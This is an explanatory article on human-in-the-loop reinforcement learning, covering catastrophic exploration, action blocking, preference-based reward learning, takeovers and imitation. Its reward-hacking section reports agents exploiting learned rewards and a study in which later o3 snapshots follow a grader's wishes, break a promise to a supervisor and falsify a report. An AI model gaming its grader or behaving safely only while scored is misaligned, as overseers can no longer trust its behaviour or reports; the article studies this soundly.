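# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: preference learning, action blocking and fixed rules as safeguards against critical mistakes

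## Where a person can step in while an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results, without being given the correct actions in advance. Researchers have used it to train game players, robots and chatbots. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person takes part in this process, for example by rating the program's behaviour or by stopping it before it breaks something. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) describe four phases in which people take part: designing the program, guiding it while it learns, evaluating the result and deploying it. The learning phase has its own danger because the program is still finding out what its actions do, and some actions cause irreversible harm.

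### The learning loop

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid of square cells in which one cell is the goal and a few contain lava. The agent receives a reward of +1 at the goal, −200 in the lava and 0 everywhere else.

The *agent* is the learning system that steers the robot. Everything outside it, including the robot's own motors and sensors, is its *environment*. At each time step the agent observes a *state* (here, the cell where the robot stands) and chooses an *action* (up, down, left or right). The environment then returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. It learns by changing this policy in response to the rewards.

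The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, with later rewards counting for less. If R₁ is the reward for the next move, R₂ the reward for the move after it, and so on, the quantity to maximise is the *return*:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the robot reaches on its fifth move is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 at the start, and one reached on its ninth move is worth 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so the shorter route is worth more.

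The whole arrangement is formally called a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the set of states, the set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

An agent that always repeated the best action it had found so far would never discover a better one, so it must sometimes try other actions, which is called *exploration*. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the agent must exploit what it has learned to earn reward now and explore to earn more later, and that it fails at the task if it does only one of the two. A common method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes its best-known action most of the time and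 a random one with a small probability ε.

### Why the agent has to make the mistake first

The simplest agents are *model-free*, meaning they cannot predict what an action will do and have only a record of how well actions have turned out. Such an agent might keep a table with one number for each pair of cell and action, its estimate of the return that follows, with every number starting at zero. When the robot first stands directly to the left of a lava cell, the entries for all four moves are still zero, so the table does not distinguish moving right, into the lava, from the other moves. That changes only after the robot has moved into the lava and received −200. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states the general problem that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action unless it has tried that action, or a similar one,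 and learned from the experience.

Random exploration makes the attempt almost inevitable. With ε = 0.1 and four directions, a robot beside the lava steps into it by chance on one visit in forty, even if its best-known action always leads away. After 28 visits, at least one such step is more likely than not. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test worlds from the AI company DeepMind, includes a version of this experiment. A robot had to cross an island without touching the water, and a side signal gave its distance from the nearest water at every step. Two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, both learned the route but stepped into the water more than 100 times in the process. Neither algorithm could use the distance signal.

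If a neural network replaces the table, one encounter with lava also lowers the estimates for cells that look similar. How much this helps depends on how similar the dangers are. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses a lava grid designed to prevent this generalization. The agent cannot see the lava, and lava on one tile might represent a dog running in front of a car while lava on the next represents a patch of ice.

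An asymptotically optimal agent is one whose behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible in whatever environment it meets. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that such an agent must "try everything" infinitely often, and so ends up either destroyed or unable to cause its own destruction.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object to the usual practice of judging learning algorithms by their average shortfall per step, because a single mistake barely affects an average over many steps. They instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If μₜ is the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, the chance of getting through T steps is μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting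 through a thousand steps. In their model, the agent can ask a mentor what to do, and the mentor's advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a closely similar one. They prove that even then, an algorithm that asks more and more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn in a setting without catastrophes, both the total shortfall and the rate of asking can fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn a high reward and can never start over. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm most of the time and asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

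The argument need not apply to an agent with a *model* of its environment, meaning anything that predicts the next state and reward, because the agent can reject an action based on a prediction. Saunders and colleagues compare such an agent to chemists, who avoid certain substances that no human has ever touched. *From Word to World* (2025) describes a working example in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Before the agent buys something, a language model predicts the outcome, and the agent completes the purchase only if the prediction is favourable. A limit of two to ten such checks gave the best results.

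Large language models also bring knowledge from their training texts. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put four of them into text versions of the DeepMind grids without explaining the rules, and found that capable models read the letter L as lava without stepping in it first. Models that recognised lava still sometimes moved into it. In one episode, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini moved up from a cell directly beneath a lava tile because it had wrongly concluded that it was in line with the safe gap. A model of the world therefore removes the need for the first mistake only where its predictions are right, and the overseer (the person who watches the agent and may step in) cannot assume they are right in places the agent has never been.

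### Which mistakes are catastrophic, and when a person can still avert them

Saunders and colleagues call an action *catastrophic* if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. When a car is learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, but driving very slowly is only poor performance, which the overseer can tolerate.

No finite penalty in the reward function can express this difference if the overseer means that a mistake must never happen. Suppose that in the lava grid the five-move route runs beside the lava, with one chance in a thousand of slipping in on the third move, while the nine-move route is perfectly safe. The short route has an expected return of about 0.49, penalty included, and the long one 0.43. An agent that maximises return takes the short route, and one trip in a thousand ends in the lava. A larger penalty lowers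 the level of risk the agent will accept, but not to zero.

An overseer has more time to prevent some catastrophes than others. A catastrophe is *locally avoidable* if a different action just before it would still avert it. Abel and colleagues give the example of a slow car, which can brake at the last second before an obstacle, while a car with a lot of momentum cannot. If braking takes seven metres per second off the speed every second, a car at walking pace stops within about 15 centimetres, but a car at 108 kilometres per hour needs about 64 metres. At that higher speed, a controller that makes ten decisions a second must start braking about twenty decisions before it would hit the obstacle. Saunders and colleagues point out that in the video game Pong, the error that loses a point often comes hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

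If a catastrophe is locally avoidable, the overseer only needs to recognise that it is imminent and know one action that prevents it. They need no skill at the task. Otherwise, they have to either foresee where the agent's current course leads or forbid an earlier step, such as driving fast near a school, and accept that most of the steps they forbid would have ended well.

### The three channels

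In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto propose that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals between agent and environment: states, actions and rewards. Unless a person rewrites the agent itself, they can step in only by changing what the agent sees, what it does or what reward it gets.

Abel and colleagues build their framework on this observation. They place a *protocol program* between the agent and the environment. Like the agent, the program receives a state and a reward and returns an action, so it can take the agent's place. It can call the agent, the human, or both. The simplest version passes everything through unchanged. If the program passes on the human's action instead of the agent's, the human is in control. In reward manipulation, the human replaces the reward before the agent receives it. The program can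 also connect the agent to a simulator and switch to the real environment only when the human declares the agent ready.

In the lava grid, a person can block the agent's action when the robot is just left of a lava cell and the agent chooses "right". The program doesn't send the blocked action to the environment, so the robot stays where it is. The program then returns the same state to the agent with a reward of −200 or worse, and the agent chooses again. The agent receives no signal that a person stepped in, so it can't distinguish the block from a wall with a penalty attached.

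The main methods of supervision all have a place on this picture:

| Method | What it does | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing behaviour | A reward model, learned from people's preferences between examples of behaviour, supplies the agent's reward | Reward |
| Takeover | A person controls the agent directly for a stretch of time | Action |
| Blocking | A person, or a blocker (a classifier trained on that person's decisions), stops single actions | Action, usually with a penalty on the reward |
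| Fixed rules | A condition written in advance allows, forbids or replaces an action | Action |
| Monitor and fallback controller | The monitor watches and raises an alarm; a simple, trusted controller then takes charge | None until the alarm, then action |
| Shield | A safeguard computed from a safety specification and a model of the environment removes or replaces unsafe actions | Action |
| Approval prompt | A person allows or denies one proposed action before it runs | Action |

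Most entries in the table belong to the action channel because a person who changes only the reward is one step late. The penalty arrives after the robot has entered the lava. To prevent the first catastrophe in the real environment, a person or an automated system has to intercept the action or keep the agent in a simulation. Altering the state can help less directly, for instance by highlighting features that make dangers easier to tell apart, but the agent can still walk into them.

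Because the framework treats the agent as a black box, the same program works with any learning algorithm. For the same reason, the agent cannot ask the person informative questions, and the person cannot tailor advice to what the agent already knows. Abel and colleagues also used a program in place of the human in their small experiments with blocking. In current robot training, a real person usually still fills that role. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which proposes giving much of the role to a second learning agent, notes that existing takeover systems generally leave the operator to watch the robot, decide when to take over and produce the correction.

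### How a safeguard goes wrong

A safeguard that blocks actions, whether a person or a program, can make two kinds of error. The *miss rate*, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the safeguard lets through. The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it stops.

Lowering one usually raises the other. Take a blocker that gives every proposed action a danger score between 0 and 1 and stops whatever scores above a threshold. Suppose the agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous:

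| Threshold | Dangerous actions let through | Miss rate | Harmless actions stopped | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 of 100 | 10% | 99 of 9,900 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 of 100 | 1% | 990 of 9,900 | 10% |

The lower threshold prevents nine more catastrophes but causes 891 more interruptions, and about ten in every eleven actions it stops are harmless. For catastrophic actions, that trade-off is often worthwhile as long as the agent can still learn its task. Saunders and colleagues, who tried human blocking on three Atari games, describe how to find this limit by starting with a very low threshold and raising it gradually until learning becomes possible. Even with a miss rate of 1 per cent, if misses are independent, the chance of stopping every one of a hundred dangerous actions is only 37 per cent.

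Both rates hold only for the kind of situation in which they were measured. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets later, and even a small shift can make the model perform badly. In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, a bridge crosses a lava lake, and in the test it lies one cell higher or lower than in training. After a million training steps, Rainbow and A2C averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test, while Çağatan and Zhao put the best possible score at about 40. In some runs the agent went straight at the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The language models did better without any training on the task, but still badly. Three of the four averaged between −34 and −55, and the best averaged −6.5. Smaller models did well after the researchers trained them directly on this environment, but that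 training makes the test less novel, and the test is meant to measure how models handle novelty.

A blocker learns from the actions an agent proposes early in training. As the agent improves, it reaches new states and proposes different actions there, so the blocker's old miss rate may no longer apply. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of oversight when the agent's behaviour starts to change, to give the blocker new examples.

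## Teaching the agent from human comparisons

Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to specify. Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but few could write a reward function for it, and fewer still could demonstrate one by steering a one-legged robot. A person can instead compare two pieces of the agent's behaviour and say which is better, and a model of those choices can supply the agent's reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this method practical for agents built on neural networks.

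### From two clips to a reward

Their procedure is a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recording.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" pairs.
3. The program fits a reward model, here a neural network that gives a number to every step, to the choices collected so far.
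4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward. The agent now behaves differently, which yields new clips.

All of this runs at the same time. The agent's only reward comes from the model. In the Atari games, the researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the model could not base its rewards on it.

To fit the model, the program needs a link between rewards and choices. Let S₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over the first clip and S₂ the sum over the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

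P₁ = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns paired comparisons into scores. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. If the two clips' summed rewards are 2 and 1, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is P₁ = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73.

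The program then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

loss = −Σ (μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂)

The sum runs over all the compared pairs, and P₂ is 1 − P₁. The values of μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the second, and ½ each for a tie. In the example, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. An unexpected answer therefore changes the predicted rewards more than an expected one.

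The person judges a whole clip, but the model has to score each step in it. It can do this because similar steps appear in many clips, and better steps appear more often in the clips the person prefers.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the probability from 73 per cent to 71. The formula also depends only on the difference between the two sums, so sums of 102 and 101 give the same probability as 2 and 1. The zero point of the learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and no particular value means "unacceptable".

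The researchers used comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, a model that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores, though in the Atari games neither was consistently better.

### What the two Atari studies found

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm supplied most of the human comparisons. Each robot task used 700 comparisons and each game used 5,500. A comparison took three to five seconds, and the total human time was between half an hour and five hours per task. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so for each game people were shown 275,000 of the 50 million steps that the agent played, or 0.55 per cent.

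On the robot tasks, the agents nearly matched agents that had received the true reward. In the games, agents trained on simulated answers based on the game's own score came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and BeamRider but never matched it in Breakout or Space Invaders. Answers from real people usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Each result with real people comes from a single training run, so small differences between games mean little. The researchers also taught an agent to do a backflip, for which no reward function existed, with 900 comparisons of their own in under an hour.

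In Q\*bert, a game about hopping over coloured blocks, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Pong, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the rallies went on endlessly. The early clips showed a beginner's play, and the reward model had captured only part of the goal. As the agent improved, it reached situations for which the model had no labels, a problem called distribution shift. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

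Another weakness is that the agent produces little worth comparing in a game where random exploration makes no progress. To address this, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert player. They then collected up to 6,800 comparisons per game, which covered 340,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.7 per cent. In most of these runs, a program rather than a person judged the comparisons.

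Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but in Enduro, where the expert played rather poorly, they held the agent back.

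### From game clips to chatbots and automatic graders

The method is used most in chatbots. For chatbots, people compare two answers to the same question instead of two clips, and the reward model scores whole answers. This is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

Language models are now also rewarded in ways that don't rely on human comparisons. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks each result, for example by running tests on a piece of code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes extensive training of this kind on coding tasks at the leading AI companies. The paper uses the word *grader* for any automatic process that scores a model's output, such as a reward model or a set of tests.

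*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes an agent trained without human comparisons. The agent searches for the answer to a question, and its reward depends on how well its answer matches the correct one. In the best run, training raised the share of test questions it answered exactly right from 9.2 to 35.2 per cent.

The scoring rule affected how much the agent searched. Agents that earned partial credit for overlapping words made fewer searches as training went on, while agents that earned credit only for exact matches kept searching more. Under RLVR, people apply their judgement before training starts, by setting the correct answers and the scoring rule. People still have to compare outputs when no program can check them, as with the tone of a reply.

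### Why comparisons come too late for the first catastrophe

Comparisons affect the agent only through the reward, so they come after it has acted, sometimes long after. In the runs with real people, Ibarz and colleagues had new clips labelled about every six hours, during which the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps.

People may also never see the catastrophe. Suppose it appears in one clip in 10,000. The 5,500 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for a game contain 11,000 clips. If a program drew these at random, the probability that none of them showed the catastrophe would be

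(1 − 1/10,000)^11,000 ≈ 0.33

If one clip in 10,000 contained a catastrophe, then in about a third of projects the people comparing clips would never see one and so could not object to it. The agent would still cause about 200 catastrophes during training, because its 50 million steps amount to two million clips of 25 steps.

A program can do better than random drawing. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, considered ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. A pool of 110,000 candidate clips would contain about 11 catastrophes on average. But a person sees one of them only if the models disagree about it, and models trained on largely the same comparisons can all make the same mistake. In some tasks this selection made the results worse, and Ibarz and colleagues found no gain from it over random choice.

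Even when a person sees a catastrophe and rejects it, the label records only which clip was better, not by how much. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100, and that the model can learn the difference only from further pairs that include something in between. For example, a driver's choice of a smooth turn over a jerky one produces the same label as their choice of an empty crossing over a collision.

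In the game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that must surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, because the extra shooting time it gained by staying underwater outweighed the small penalty for the end of a game. A larger penalty for catastrophes would help only after the first catastrophe, as in the lava grid.

Comparisons can make a catastrophe rarer once people have seen examples of it, and those examples do no harm if the agent learns in a simulator. Where no simulator exists, defenders of the method propose building one from data and asking people about behaviour that has not happened yet.

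### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It starts with a *dynamics model*, which learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action. In the main example, the researchers trained this model on recordings of random movement. A program then uses the dynamics model to invent short stretches of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The program trains several reward models on these labels so that it can tell where they disagree.

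The program looks for four kinds of behaviour to show:

| Invented behaviour | What the person's label adds |
|---|---|
| The reward models disagree about it | An answer where the models are unsure |
| Predicted reward is very high | A chance to catch bad behaviour that the models wrongly reward |
| Predicted reward is very low | Examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary recordings |
| It differs from everything labelled so far | Coverage of neglected situations |

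For each kind, the program searches for the stretch of behaviour τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). J measures how well τ fits the purpose, p is its probability according to the dynamics model, and λ sets the weight given to realism. When λ is zero, the program can generate situations that could never arise. Allowing this helped in one of the tests, but in a car-racing game the unrealistic clips were hard to interpret, and fully realistic ones gave the best results.

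Once the rewards look right, the agent plans by predicting where different sequences of actions would lead and scoring each with the reward model. It then starts on the sequence with the highest score. Because it predicts outcomes before acting, it can avoid a danger it has never encountered.

In the clearest experiment, the agent had to cross a square to a goal without entering a trap. During training it started near the goal, far from the trap, but in the test it started in the opposite corner, close to the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Agents whose labels came only from behaviour in the training environment did not learn about any unsafe states, and they failed 75 per cent of the time.

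The test conditions favored ReQueST, however. A program simulated the user, the researchers wrote the dynamics model for this task by hand, and a question could be about any point in the square, so the trap was easy to find. When the agent started from the same place in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Random movement can also run into the dangers the method is supposed to avoid, so Reddy and colleagues suggest recording careful human demonstrations instead.

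Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent saw a small arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. The arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere and not to fall off. In these 160 hours they produced about 15,000 recordings for the dynamics model. One contractor then watched generated clips and used the mouse to draw a curve for each, high when the agent was close to an apple and at the bottom of the scale as soon as it came near the edge. In ten hours, the contractor drew 500 of these *reward sketches* for random behaviour and 200 for behaviour that the first reward model had scored very high or very low.

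In the finished system, the agent imagined 128 possible sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first half of the best one and then planned again. The comparison was with R2D2, a model-free agent that received the true reward:

| | ReQueST | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls during training | 3 to 20 times fewer than R2D2, all of them by contractors | More than 900, even in the best case |
| Apples eaten, out of 3 | About 2 | 3 |

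More careful contractors could bring the number of falls in training close to zero. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, the finished agent was about as safe as before. The sketches had taught it to stay away from the edge, so it did not need to see a fall.

That result depends on a visible zone of danger before the accident. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup can go from safe to broken in an instant. The method also needs people who can recognise unsafe states and explore safely themselves, which rules out most people for a task like flying a helicopter.

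The learned simulator was the weakest part. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. The simulator was too inaccurate for checking whether the agent was ready, so the researchers chose the settings of their reward models by testing the resulting agents in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this would not be possible in a real application. The experiment shows that people can teach an agent about a danger it has never encountered, but it does not provide a way to confirm before deployment that the agent has learned to avoid it.

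### When the learned reward is wrong

*Reward hacking* means collecting a high reward in a way that the overseer did not intend. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the danger with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Learned rewards are vulnerable to reward hacking because they are reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have labelled. Training pushes the agent towards whatever has the highest predicted reward, including behaviour for which the prediction is wrong.

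Ibarz and colleagues showed this by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. They saw no lasting reward hacking when labelling continued during training, because annotators could mark an exploit as bad once it had become common in the agent's play. This is good enough for a video game, but the correction comes too late if the exploit is itself catastrophic.

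Labels that accurately reflect a person's judgement can also teach the wrong thing. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down every death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. Labelling errors, which affected 5 to 10 per cent of the human labels, did little harm in most games but serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

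A hand-written addition to a learned reward can create a new loophole. Rahtz and colleagues gave their agent a bonus when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, because an apple disappears when the agent eats it. The agent also learned to trigger the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

Watching clips can reveal all of these faults, but it cannot reliably reveal *reward-seeking*. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it forms beliefs about its grader and acts on what it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that shares their aims.

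To separate the two, they trained copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and not how any AI behaves, so the model could not simply imitate an example. If R is the share of programs with single quotation marks, the measure is

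gap = R(grader wants single, leadership double) − R(grader wants double, leadership single)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied the method to four snapshots from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later snapshots followed the grader more, while the balance between the other parties changed little. In a further test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task that tempted it to break the promise. The share of runs in which it broke its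 word depended on what it believed about the grader:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report. Deliberately training models to reward hack also increased the effect. On one coding-style choice, it raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

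In two of the four main coding tests, the increase over o3's training was small or uncertain. The increase might also reflect later snapshots absorbing the documents better, although the researchers examined this explanation and found that it did not adequately account for the change. The grader in the documents checked code automatically, so the experiment does not directly show that a reward model built from human comparisons has the same effect. But the definition covers such a reward model, and the same reasoning applies, because predicting what will score well helps a model earn reward under almost any scoring rule.

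It is unclear how often training leads to reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model in which more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to prevail. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of several motives that training can favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

More comparisons of the same kind would not show whether a particular agent avoids dangerous actions only to earn reward. Højmark and colleagues argue that even a wider range of training situations may fail to remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments earns a high reward in the new situations too. Such an agent might avoid a dangerous action throughout training and still take it once it concludes that nothing is scoring its behavior.

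## Taking over the controls and learning from the takeover

Unlike a comparison, a *takeover* can correct the agent before an accident, much as a driving instructor can with dual controls. The agent acts on its own while the person watches. When trouble nears, the person takes the controls, steers the agent to safety and then hands control back. If aₙ is the action the agent chose and aₕ is the person's action, the environment receives

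a = I × aₕ + (1 − I) × aₙ

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise.

A program can learn how to get out of trouble from the person's actions, and it can treat the moment of the takeover as a sign that the agent was doing something wrong. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says a log should record the agent's proposed action separately from the one the robot carried out. The log should also record why the person stepped in, because pulling a robot arm away from danger teaches something different from showing it how to finish the job.

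### Why copying an expert drifts

A person could instead demonstrate the task, and a program could train a policy to choose the same actions. This is called *behaviour cloning*, and its weakness is that the demonstrations contain only the situations the expert gets into. Suppose a car learns from a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. A small steering error takes the car towards the kerb, where it has no examples to follow, so it is more likely to make another error and drift further out.

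*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much worse than the expert an imitating policy can do. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance that the policy departs from the expert's choice in a state the expert visits. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. On a drive of 1,000 steps with ε = 1/10,000, the policy makes 0.1 errors on average, but one error can spoil up to 1,000 steps, so the bound is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Doubling the length of the drive raises the bound to 400.

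Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

The expert now gives examples near the kerb, because the learner goes there. The extra cost of the best policy found this way is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in the states the learners reach and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always undo an error at a cost of 5, then uTε at the same error rate is 5 × 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.5 instead of 100, and doubling the length of the drive only doubles it.

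The guarantee holds only if some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert well in all these states, including the awkward ones, and the number of rounds needed grows with u and T. The expert must also be able to recover quickly, because if u grows in proportion to T, the bound is back to T² and DAgger offers no improvement. This happens when a car goes over a cliff, since nothing the expert does afterwards lowers the cost. The theorem therefore helps more with mistakes that an overseer could tolerate than with catastrophic ones.

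Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. With behaviour cloning, more laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the behaviour-cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance and so had never shown how to get free.

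In its simplest form, DAgger leaves the learner in control while the expert only says which action they would take. That works in a racing game, where a kart that falls off is put back on the track, but it would be reckless in a real car. A variant called HG-DAgger ("human-gated") lets the person take the controls when the policy performs badly, and adds those corrections to the training examples.

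### Learning to drive without a reward

Imitation learning treats the person's action as the right answer, but reinforcement learning can use the same takeovers as evidence of what the person wants. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduces HACO, a method that does this in a driving simulator. A person sat with their hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over. The agent received no reward from the environment.

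In place of a reward, HACO learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. Whenever the person takes over, the program records both actions and adjusts Q to reduce

Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, aₕ)

so that the person's action scores higher than the one it replaced. The program also moves the value of each action towards the discounted value of what follows, as in ordinary reinforcement learning but with the reward left out. An action that leads to situations the person handles well therefore gains value too. As long as nobody takes over, the agent also earns credit for varying its actions, which makes it explore.

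This scheme has a loophole. Q describes the agent and the person driving together, so the edge of the road can look like a good place to be, because the person takes over there and drives well. In a run without any charge for takeovers, the agent headed straight for the boundary, and it completed none of its test drives. HACO therefore subtracts a cost at the first step of each takeover:

C = 1 − cos θ

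where θ is the angle between the agent's action and the person's, taken as vectors of steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are opposite.

A fixed penalty of 1 per takeover would be simpler, but it can punish correct actions because people react late. The agent may already be steering back to safety by the time the person takes the wheel. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, the agent learned to stay parked at the starting point.

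Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the person drove 8,316, or 28 per cent. The test drives used new roads and had no human backup:

| Method | Steps of experience | Collisions in training | Test drives completed | Collisions per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning (SAC) with a collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
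| IWR, which imitates and gives takeovers extra weight | 50,000 | 77 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| Behaviour cloning | 36,000 | None | 1% | 1.00 |
| Human driver | – | – | 98% | 0.16 |

HACO had about 90 times fewer collisions in training than SAC, but it also trained for 33 times fewer steps. Per thousand steps, HACO had 1.0 collisions and SAC had 2.8, though all of HACO's steps come from the early period when an agent knows least. Much of the reduction in collisions therefore came from HACO needing fewer steps. Its 30 collisions happened with a person's hands on the wheel. The finished agent was no safer than the one trained by SAC, and it collided about five times as often as a human driver. It also drove timidly and often gave way at junctions, because people had usually slowed the car down when they took over. The main result comes from three runs and each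 variation from one, with one driver per experiment.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on the risk during training. Let h be the chance that the person's own action at a given step is unsafe, and m the chance that an unsafe action by the agent gets past them. With discount factor γ, the discounted sum of the failure probabilities is at most

(h + m) / (1 − γ)

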